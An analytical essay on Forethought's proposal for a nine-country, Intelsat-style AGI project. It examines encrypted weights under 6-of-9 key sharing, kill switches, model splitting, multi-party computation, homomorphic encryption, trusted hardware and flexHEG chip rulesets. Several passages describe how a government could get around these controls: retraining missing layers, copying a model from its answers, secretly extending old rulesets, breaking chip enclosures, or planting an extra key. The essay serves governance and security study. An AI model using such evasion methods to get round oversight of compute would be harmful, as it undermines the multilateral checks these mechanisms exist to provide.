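The model for the project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran communications satellites. Of the nine founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence with one another, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is not a founder, because its absence might make it easier for China to join later.

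The members would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. They would also agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

Forethought worries that the United States might take over the data centres once AGI exists, so it proposes that the project encrypt the weights, "if technically feasible", and give each founding country a part. Unlocking the weights would then take two-thirds of the founders. A footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

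The proposal also aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would have to replace by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with an interim arrangement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members started negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. Intelsat then faced competition from national and regional satellites and from fibre-optic cables, and was privatised in 2001. A nine-country project might change as much in less time, so its founders would need a way to move the key to a new set of holders.

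### Votes and key shares

Members vote in proportion to their equity, but each founder gets the same share of the key:

| Group | Equity | Shares of the key |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 1 |
| Eight other founders | 15% in total | 8 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0 |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% | 0 |

Unlocking the weights requires two-thirds of the nine founders, so any six can do it, with or without the United States, and any four can prevent it. For example, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia could together stop the project from using its own model.

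The United States has at least 52% of the votes, about 28 times as many as the average other founder. Most questions need only a simple majority, so it can settle them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values it is trained to follow, need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States can veto any of them.

A group of countries can therefore meet the technical threshold without meeting the legal one, or the reverse. Suppose six founders want to deploy a model and the United States objects. They lose the vote, but they can still unlock the weights and run the model in data centres outside America. If instead the United States wants to deploy a model and the other eight founders object, it needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, which it might get from countries that joined later. It would then be legally allowed to deploy the model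 but unable to unlock the weights.

This second case could arise under the draft treaty but not under the rule in the main text, where a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the objectors would win. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote. It also omits the kill switches and the encrypted weights. A government that signed the draft as written would give up its own frontier training without getting any of the safeguards against American control.

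The draft also lets companies buy equity but not vote, which creates another problem. If the project counts only equity that carries votes, and companies buy 22 of the 23 points on offer, the United States has 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. It would have a larger share at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points, with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. In either case, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Forethought presumably doesn't intend this, since the main text gives the United States 52% of the votes.

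The founders could make the key match the rule in the main text. They could split the key into two numbers that add up to it, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five could rebuild it. Unlocking would then take the United States and five others. The American number could itself be divided among several institutions, so that a president could not use it alone. But the United States could lock everyone else out by refusing to take part, whereas under the original 6-of-9 rule any six of the others could rebuild the key without it. The founders would have to weigh the risk of an American refusal against that of an American seizure.

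Forethought has a good argument for involving several democracies. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of being willing to misuse the project, the chance that at least six were willing would be about 0.006%. The real figure is higher because the leaders' choices are not independent. An American president could put pressure on allies that rely on the United States for trade or defence, and would need to persuade only five. The allies could push back. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought proposes that the allies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States.

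### Kill switches

Forethought does not specify what a kill switch would do, or whether one leader could use it alone. If any founder can shut down every data centre, the United States gains little by seizing them, because eight other governments can each make them useless. But any of the nine could also shut the project down by mistake or out of malice. If each had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9% a year and 36% over five years.

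A founder could also use the switch for extortion. If the project were worth $1 trillion, an average small founder's 1.9% share would be worth $19 billion, and destroying the project with the switch would cost the other owners $981 billion. If that founder demanded $50 billion to leave the switch alone, the others might well believe the threat, because the founder had so little to lose by comparison. By Schelling's reasoning, the switch would give a very strong bargaining position to a government, or to a hacker who broke into its systems.

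Requiring two founders to agree would reduce the annual chance of a wrongful shutdown in the example to about 0.3%, if their mistakes were independent. Any two of the eight other founders could still respond to an American seizure. The project could also let two founders order a temporary pause but require six to wreck the chips.

The switch also has to work while the host government is trying to disable it. If Germany's switch sends a signal to a data centre in Texas, American officials can cut the cable first. The data centre could instead shut down whenever it stopped receiving regular permission to run, perhaps through rules built into its chips. Cutting the cable would then trigger the shutdown, but so would an ordinary network failure, unless the data centre could operate for some days without contact.

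Forethought thinks the United States might reject kill switches entirely, and credits Lukas Finnveden, who worked on the coups report, with a milder version. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. A founder with 6% of the chips could then do only limited damage, which would leave it little scope for extortion. But if the United States owned half the chips, it would still have them after the others destroyed theirs, and the project might continue under American control at about half its former speed.

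### Why encrypted weights are hard to use

A chip produces an answer by multiplying numbers that represent the user's text by the model's weights, and an ordinary chip can do this only if the weights are readable. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, the weights are therefore readable in the memory of the machines that run the model. Half of those machines would be in the United States, the country the encryption is supposed to guard against.

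If the founders responded by unlocking the weights only for major decisions, the project's researchers would not have the model they need every day, because running it inside the project is not on the list of major decisions. If the founders unlock the weights once for research, the hosts can copy them. If the founders insist on approving every use, they gain control over daily business that the voting rules leave to the United States.

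Ideally, the founders could use the model together without any of them having a complete copy. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) calls this shared model governance, meaning that every party must consent each time anyone runs or trains the model. The four main ways to attempt it differ enormously in how much computation they require.

### Splitting the model

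A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In model splitting, different parties hold different layers. Martic and colleagues, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describe a training step with two parties:

1. Alice runs the data through the first layer, which she holds, and sends the results to Bob.
2. Bob runs them through the remaining layers and measures the error in the final answer.
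3. Bob works backwards to find out how his layers should change, and sends Alice the information she needs to correct hers.
4. Alice updates her layer.

Neither Alice nor Bob can run or train the model without the other, and doing so together takes little more computation than usual. But the method has no mathematical guarantee, because Bob has most of the model and can try to train a replacement for Alice's layer.

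Martic and colleagues measured how hard this is, assuming that Bob has all the training data. They trained several networks, replaced part of each with random numbers, and retrained it until it performed as well as before. For two networks that classified photographs, retraining took about 40% of the computation used in the original training. Reaching a somewhat lower standard often took much less. The number of weights in the missing part made little difference. Networks that had learned to play video games were harder to repair, apparently because a damaged network no longer reached the situations it needed to learn from. When they gave one of these networks the record of its earlier play, retraining became much easier.

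The 40% figure reflects only the researchers' own methods, and they thought much faster ones probably existed. It also comes from networks that were tiny by current standards. Even if the figure held for AGI, a government that had just seized the world's most valuable technology would probably pay 40% of the training cost to complete it.

Splitting also fits a 6-of-9 rule badly. If nine countries hold one part each, all nine must take part, and any one of them can stop the model. To let any six run it, the project would have to give each part to at least four countries, because three might be absent. To ensure that no five countries held every part, it would need a separate part for each group of four, or 126 parts in total. Each country would hold 56 of them, or 44% of the model, and any five countries would lack just one part. Many models have fewer than 126 layers, so the project would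 have to split individual layers. Martic and colleagues expected a network with such pieces missing to be easy to repair, because networks can learn to cope with random gaps within their layers.

#### Training in pieces

Splitting has become much more practical since 2018. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet in 40 days. They divided the model into seven stages, and each computer held one stage at a time. In total, 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, joined and left during training. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional data centre, and the model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

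Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever had all the weights. But their company, Pluralis Research, ran the services that saved copies of the model during training, so an outsider would want to know how it stored those copies. The model was also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token (a token is a word or part of a word), training took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. The draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, nearly 40,000 times as many.

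*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger model, with 72 billion weights, that was also trained over the internet, but each participant held the whole model and the organisers published it. They wanted to share the model widely, which is the opposite of what a nine-country project would want.

A spy could also collect the parts of a split model one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a way to prevent this by regularly changing the parts without changing the whole, much as keyholders refresh their shares of a key. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The holders agree on a random number, say 2, then multiply the first part by it and divide the second by it, which gives 12 and 2.5. The product is still 30, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. The real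 system does this with large matrices.

On a model with about a billion weights, making such a change every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3%. When Long and colleagues tried to repair a model assembled from parts taken at different times, they needed at least 60% of the computation required to train it from scratch. They ran these tests on a single machine. The protection also assumes that most participants are honest, and if all the holders save their parts at the same moment, the parts still fit together. The researchers acknowledge that a model is harder to inspect when nobody has all of it. This matters for an AGI project, whose members would want to check that the model had no secret loyalty to one of them.

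Distance causes a further delay. If the nine countries hold consecutive parts of the model and each hop between them takes 80 milliseconds, a token takes at least 0.72 seconds, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least two hours. The project could work on many requests at once, so its total output would fall less than the speed of each answer.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation gives a much stronger guarantee than splitting layers. Each party holds a random-looking share of every weight, and the parties compute on the shares without combining them. The parties can add two shared numbers by each adding their own shares, but multiplication requires random numbers prepared in advance.

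Suppose two parties want to multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 2, again keeping only remainders after division by 11. A third party, the dealer, has prepared random numbers *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 and their product *c* = 2. Each number is divided into two shares that add up to it:

| | Weight | Input | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Party 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

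Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight and announces the result. The two results add up to 1. The parties do the same with the input and *b*, and again get 1. Neither party can learn the weight or the input from these totals, because *a* and *b* are random and neither party knows them. Each party then adds its share of *c*, the first total times its share of *b*, and the second total times its share of *a*. Party 1 also adds the product of the two totals. Party 1 gets 8 + 5 + 6 + 1 = 20, which becomes 9, and party 2 gets 5 + 7 + 7 = 19, which becomes 8. Together they have 17, which becomes 6, the right answer.

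A language model needs billions of multiplications for each token, and other operations that are harder to do on shares. An early system, PUMA, took about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion weights, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services. Specialised chips and better methods have since made this much faster. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers, each with one graphics chip, processed 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in 10.6 seconds. They also needed 160 gigabytes of random material, which takes 6.6 seconds to generate and can be used only once.

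The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, about 50 times as many. If the time and data needed rose in proportion, processing 64 tokens would take about nine minutes and use up 8 terabytes of random numbers. *FuseFSS* also assumes that the two servers follow the rules and don't collude, whereas the founders would need protection against five governments that broke the rules and colluded. That protection would require more communication, over longer distances. The founders would also have to agree on who prepared the random numbers, because a dealer who shared them with one party could expose the other's secrets.

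### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer without having the key. ElGamal encryption, which the cryptographers' election used, allows this for multiplication. In the earlier example, the message 9 became the pair 8 and 18. Encrypting the message 2 with a random exponent of 1 gives the pair 2 and 9. Multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together, then taking remainders after division by 23, gives 16 and 1. The secret key decrypts this pair to 18, which is 9 × 2.

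A neural network also needs addition, and fully homomorphic encryption allows both. The usual scheme for AI can do only a limited number of multiplications before it has to refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow step called bootstrapping.

This could in principle suit a nine-country project very well. Martic and colleagues pointed out that an untrusted party could train an encrypted model while several others shared the key. An American data centre could hold the complete encrypted model and run it, but six founders would have to help decrypt each answer, so they would control each use of the model. If the United States seized the data centre, it could not read anything it found there.

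Nearly all current research on homomorphic encryption protects the user's data rather than the model's weights. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) explains that the usual arrangement leaves the weights readable because the aim is to hide a customer's question from the company answering it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that their system does not protect the weights.

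Running a model on encrypted data is still very slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used eight graphics chips to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B in 43 seconds. One chip reads an unencrypted prompt of that length in about 0.02 seconds, so encryption used roughly 17,000 times as much chip time. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time for a similar task to 21.6 seconds, also on eight chips.

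A model takes far longer to write an answer than to read a prompt, because it produces the answer one token at a time. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) projects that bootstrapping alone would take about 26 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B, even when the system stores and reuses earlier results. At that rate, a reply of 130 tokens, or about 100 words, would take more than two days.

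Encrypting the weights as well would take even more computation. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B would need 112 terabytes in the form their encryption requires, and reduced this about a hundredfold by exploiting patterns in how the readable weights are stored. Encrypted weights look random, so this method would probably not work on them.

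Encryption has improved quickly, and a hundredfold gain over several years is plausible. A project that needs to run very large models today cannot rely on it, but might use it for occasional questions to a small model.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner. If the founders used one, the chip would produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running. Each founder would check the statement and send its share of the key to the chip in encrypted form. With six shares, the chip could decrypt the weights inside the protected area and run the approved program. The data centre's operators would see only encrypted data going in and out.

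Running a model in such an environment adds little overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which it was less than 7%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested versions built into ordinary processors on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, and found that they reduced output by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. It calls such environments the only practical protection currently available for running language models. In *EnclaveX* (2026), checking the attestation did not slow the model any further.

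To get this speed, the founders would have to trust the hardware. The readable weights would be inside a chip in the host's own building, protected only by the chip's design, whereas in the other three methods the host lacks something it needs to recover them. A government could open the machine, tap its connections and spend years looking for a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, thought their design needed some protections that today's AI chips still lacked.

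The attestation is another weak point, because the founders rely on the manufacturer's signature to tell a genuine chip from a fake. Nvidia and Intel, which made the chips that *EnclaveX* used, are American companies. If the American government could secretly force a manufacturer to sign for a fake chip, the other founders would send their shares to a machine that saved the weights. Apple's vault had a similar weakness, because outsiders could not check which program it ran.

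The founders could combine trusted hardware with model splitting. Machines in the United States would hold half of the layers and machines abroad would hold the rest, which would add some delay to each token. If the Americans seized the machines on their soil, they would get only half the model, and they would have to break the chips' security to read even that. Nobody has tried this with a model nearly as large as an AGI project's, but both techniques exist and are cheap enough to use.

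### Training a replacement

A member that cannot get the weights might still train its own model. The founders' experts would know how the project's model worked, what data it had used and which approaches had failed, and they could take that knowledge home even if every share of the key stayed safe. The project would be more likely to delay a determined member than to stop it.

Suppose the original training took four months and used all of the project's data centres. The United States, with half of them, would need eight months to repeat it. If the project had split the model and the United States held some of the layers, it would need about 3.2 months, assuming retraining took 40% of the original computation, as Martic and colleagues found. If better methods had since halved the computation required, these times would fall to four months and 1.6 months. By this measure, dividing a key protects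 a project better than dividing the model, because a share of a key gives its holder no part of the model to build on.

A member could also train a new model on the original's answers. Long and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers imitated translation systems using their outputs, and others that recovered one layer of a commercial language model by querying it. These experiments don't show how closely anyone could copy an AGI this way. But the members would use the project's model heavily, and it would be hard to tell whether a government was collecting answers for training or just asking many questions. The project would need to limit and record each member's use.

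The draft treaty forbids members to train models above 10²⁷ operations without approval, and requires oversight to ensure that approved models cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The project could lower the 10²⁷ limit as methods improved, and would need to, because a member that started with the project's methods and a large collection of its answers might train a dangerous model with far fewer operations.

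Kill switches would help most here. Encrypting the weights prevents a member that breaks the agreement from using the existing model, and the switches can deprive it of the chips it would need to train another. But the American cloud companies also own large data centres outside the project, which the switches would not affect. The other founders could stop supplying the United States with chips and the machines that make them, but it could go on using the chips it already had.

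## Proposals to build shared rules into AI chips

Locking one model does not stop a project's leaders from training another, but they would need chips to do so. If the chips could not run large training jobs without outsiders' approval, the limit would also apply to later models.

The most detailed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The idea came from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, and the British government research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes chips that can prove to outsiders how their owner has used them without revealing trade secrets. The chips could also enforce a ruleset by checking it before they run a computation. The power to change the ruleset could belong to the chip's owner, to a group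 of states or to anyone in between.

### How a chip would enforce a rule

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor, a small second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, encrypt what leaves, and block computations that break the ruleset.

Suppose the ruleset forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip would need centuries to do that much work, so the guarantee processors have to add up the work of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest this method:

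1. Each chip starts with an empty memory and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of the operations that went into the result, listed chip by chip.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already on the log, it keeps the higher count.
4. If the total reaches the limit, the processors halt the job.

Listing the chips separately avoids counting work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total at A would come to 5,000 instead of 3,000.

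A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping training just below it, saving the half-trained model and feeding it back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying large unexplained inputs by three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in ten separate runs would then take more than two years.

A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine wire whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills it. If inspectors visit regularly, the enclosure may only need to show that someone has opened it. But to enforce rules on an owner who no longer cooperates, it must disable the chip before the owner can reach the guarantee processor. One way is to build thousands or millions of tiny components called antifuses into the AI chip. A high voltage would permanently switch them on and leave the chip useless. A false alarm would destroy the chips in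 one enclosure, a much smaller loss than losing the only copy of a model's weights.

The guarantee processor can only enforce rules about things it can measure. It can count operations, and might confirm that a developer ran a required safety test. But if someone uses a model to search for flaws in a computer system, the processor can't detect whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them. It also couldn't detect whether a chief executive who asked for a political strategy meant to advise a client or seize power.

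### What exists in 2026

Nobody has yet combined these parts into a working system that could govern a large data centre.

| Part | What exists | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Security processors, programmable network cards and open-source designs for secure chips | A processor that checks large AI jobs automatically and that rival states trust |
| Enclosure | Sealed boxes for small devices that store keys | A box that lets out the heat of an AI chip, up to 1,200 watts, and resists a state's engineers |
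| Fuses | Antifuses that store small amounts of permanent data | Enough of them inside an AI chip to disable it reliably |
| Rule changes | Updates signed by a manufacturer | Updates that several states must sign |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and put on-chip counting of operations, including flexHEG, in the second-lowest of four readiness classes. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, engineers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, and two funders gave such projects about $4 million. The post says no flexHEG project was active at the time of posting, because hardware security is expensive and brings in little revenue. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measured a chip's power use, which falls far short of checking every computation.

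Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Anthropic thinks its models might at least double the pace of AI progress as soon as early 2027. Petrie and Aarne think it might be possible to fit a simpler version to existing machines within two to four years, for example by replacing their network cards. However, an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip.

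*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes another design, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Each block would stop its part of the chip unless it received signed permission to continue. Ansari gives figures of 10,000 blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor. In principle, the blocks could require permission from several independent parties.

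A project could also try to prove claims about its computations with cryptography alone, on ordinary chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes this as possible in theory but extremely expensive for AI.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to building rules into chips is persuading countries and companies to adopt them, not technical feasibility. This may be true of chips that only have to resist ordinary companies, but it is less convincing when the chips have to resist governments, because Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today.

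### Changing the rules

AI methods change quickly, so a fixed ruleset would soon be out of date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme for updating the rules. A few approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a signing key, and the manufacturer builds the matching public keys into every chip. The chips accept a new ruleset only if all the approvers have signed it.

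Unanimity prevents one government from using the chips against another, for instance through a rule that slows a rival's data centres. But any approver can block a rule that the others consider urgent. The approver least worried about AI therefore decides how much risk everyone takes, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is hardly worried.

Even when all the approvers agree, a chip's owner might not install the new ruleset. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each update expire, perhaps after three months by the chip's own clock. The chip then stops working until the owner installs a newer update. This keeps everyone up to date, but it lets a single approver shut down the whole system by refusing to sign the next update. An approver could use this power to extort concessions. If it had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, it could also switch off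 everyone else's.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current ruleset so that the chips keep running while negotiations continue. However, this allows a less visible kind of cheating. Suppose five approvers learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter ruleset. If one signature is enough for an extension, one of them can also secretly extend the old ruleset and use it in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that a stricter ruleset existed.

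Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder but shutdowns easier. If *e* of *n* approvers can extend the ruleset, *e* dishonest approvers can keep the old one alive, while *n* − *e* + 1 can block an extension. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With five approvers:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to keep old rules secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
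|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three of five is a reasonable compromise. With only three approvers, a majority rule lets any two threaten the third with a shutdown.

Technical measures could help with secret extensions. Chips could give inspectors proof of which ruleset they were running, although a state might claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two rulesets for the same period. They leave the details to future research.

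The lifetime of an update also determines how long an owner can ignore a new restriction. In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple (2025) wants chips that can receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. No group of governments could examine a ruleset in ten minutes, so the approvers should use that speed only to pause large training runs.

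### Vetoes and votes

Instead of requiring every approver's signature, the chips could accept any update with *k* of *n* votes. A state that wants to be able to block changes then needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or four in a 6-of-9 scheme. (Aarne and Petrie print *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

Voting stops a single objector from blocking a necessary rule, but it lets a majority impose rules that harm a minority. Six votes could pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly in one country, or force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to protect itself, which would amount to a veto. They add that states might accept weaker protection if none of them knew which would lead, because each would want the rest to be able to restrain whichever state led.

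The government that hosts the leading project would probably insist on a veto, and it is also the one the others most need to restrain. This is a strong argument for using votes rather than vetoes to guard against leadership capture.

Dalrymple also wants the signers to be able to change who signs, so that a scheme started by one or two governments could admit others without anyone making new chips. But in a 6-of-9 scheme, six signers could expel the other three. If they kept a two-thirds threshold, four of the remaining six could then expel two more, leaving four states in control of chips that nine had agreed to govern. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of change, and changes to the list of signers should have one of the highest. Requiring unanimity would go too far, because the signers could then never replace a lost key.

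### Permanent limits on future rules

Dalrymple's original design goes further by allowing updates that irreversibly narrow the rules anyone can adopt later. For example, the approvers could promise that the chips would never report their location to a government, and the chips would then reject any future ruleset that required them to. This would protect users even if the approvers changed their minds or lost power to worse people.

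To do this, each chip would need a bottom layer of software that nobody could update, much as Apple froze its vault by destroying the administrators' cards. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to invent a formal language for rules, define ideas such as "backdoor" in it, and get the permanent layer right the first time. They also couldn't replace the layer's signature algorithm if someone broke it.

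Political promises are even harder to write as code. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rulesets that favour particular states. A cap on how fast chips can read their memory would formally apply to every country, but might affect only the country that makes the fastest memory. A program that checked the rule's text would not detect this, because the unfairness depends on who owns which chips. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with the power to set rules would choose to restrict themselves.

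#### Ratchets

A ratchet is a simpler kind of permanent limit, under which the rules can only become looser. The chips accept a new ruleset only if it permits every computation the current one permits.

The ratchet rejects any update that forbids a computation the chips now permit. This blocks abusive rules, such as one that cuts off a rival's research, but it also blocks repairs. Suppose a bug lets a developer disguise a forbidden training run as a weather simulation. A fix would forbid the disguised run, which the chips now permit, so the ratchet would reject it. The chips can't make an exception for repairs, because repairs and abusive rules both shrink the set of permitted computations and differ only in purpose.

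Designers would not have to program the comparison to get a ratchet. Aarne and Petrie point out that chips without forced updates already have one in practice, because owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. Owners who exploit a bug are therefore the least likely to install the fix.

A ratchet would also prevent anyone from lowering a limit on training operations as methods became more efficient. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet suiting one situation, in which governments respond to a serious AI accident by introducing chips that permit almost no large computations, then add exceptions as they learn which computations are safe.

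A ratchet protects chip owners from the people who make the rules. But in an AGI project, the leaders own the chips and would benefit from looser rules, so their partners need protection from the chip owners.

#### A baseline of permitted computation

A baseline ruleset is a permanent minimum that a chip returns to when its current ruleset expires. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow outside connection, plus specific programs that the authorities had already approved. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A hospital could keep using an approved model while the approvers argued, so refusing to sign an update would do less damage. States might also be more willing to give up a veto if losing a vote could not make their chips useless.

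The baseline would be hard to build, and nobody could reliably repair it, since owners could refuse to install the fix. Approving a model could also turn out to be a mistake, because people may discover what it can do only long after its release. If an AGI project's baseline included the latest model, the leaders could keep using that model after their partners had withdrawn consent. The permanent list should therefore contain only older models that the partners would be content to let the leaders use unsupervised.

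### When one state escapes

In Aarne and Petrie's most worrying scenario, a state secretly finds a flaw in the chips' software, switches off the ruleset on many of its own chips, and starts training models that the agreement forbids. When the other states find out, they try to loosen the rules so that they can catch up. But the update needs every approver's signature and the cheating state refuses to sign, so the device keeps restricting everyone else.

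The expiry rule could make this worse, because the honest states' chips stop if the cheating state also blocks an extension. If a majority vote is enough to extend, the chips keep running, but under the old limits. The honest states could try to break into their own chips, which might take months and destroy many of them, or build new chips without guarantee processors, which would take longer.

If one state cheated under a 6-of-9 voting scheme, the other eight could release themselves from the commitment without its consent. But any six states could also do this when nobody had cheated, which makes the original commitment weaker.

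The danger depends mainly on the kind of flaw. If the state has to open each enclosure by hand, it can free only a limited number of chips at first, and the others may notice in time. A software flaw could free all the state's chips at once. Dalrymple argues that engineers can eliminate exploitable software bugs by proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and cites a 2013–2017 project by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Dalrymple expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, but is less certain that engineers can secure the hardware against physical attack. If Dalrymple is right, a sudden escape would be much less likely, but a slow one would still be possible.

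The states could avoid the trap by using the chips only to verify what each state had done. The chips would not block anything, so if one state cheated, the others could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than a shared ruleset. Its main weakness is that every state would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could lead to a very fast race.

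### Whether cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would gain by breaking the agreement. There are two rival blocs, and staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one of them defects, the agreement collapses into a race. With probability P(doom), the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise, the defector wins with probability P(W|D) and gets U(W), or loses and gets 0. Defection does not pay if

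U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so defection does not pay if the defector's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 74%. (Their main text rounds this to 75%, at which defection would be worth 1.0125 and would just pay.) The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win:

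| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Defection does not pay if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Two equally matched blocs would each have about a 50% chance of winning without a head start, so in the last row defection is worthwhile even if the other side discovers it immediately. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable, but note that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put the figure between 2 and 10.

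If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, even a state that is certain to win does not gain by defecting. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print as 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2, but when it is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed one is 25%. In that case, the agreement would wrongly appear safe at a 30% chance of catastrophe, although a state with more than a 36% chance of winning would gain by defecting.

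The model also assigns losing to a rival the same value as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the 74% in the main example would fall only slightly, to about 70%. The value of winning affects the result much more.

A state that secretly frees its chips from the shared rules has a better chance of winning, because the other side needs time to free its own. Aarne and Petrie expect a shared ruleset to be less stable than verification alone, mainly for this reason. The exception is a world in which a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, since a response would then come too late. They did not find such a world plausible in 2025.

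### One project that controls the chip supply

The model assumes a rival that can race. If one AGI project is far ahead and its leaders also control the supply of chips, their chance of winning is close to 100%. With the values in the main example, breaking the rules is then worth 1.35 and keeping them is worth 1. A leader who valued personal control of a state at 10 would be deterred only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 90%. Such a leader might also think the danger was low, because there would be no race. With verification alone, the partners would learn of the breach when they could do little about it, so the chips would have to block the breach.

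Leaders who control the chip supply can avoid the rules by making chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie admit that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave a shared ruleset this way, though the other states would have some time to react. The leaders could also install a guarantee processor that secretly accepts an extra key of their own.

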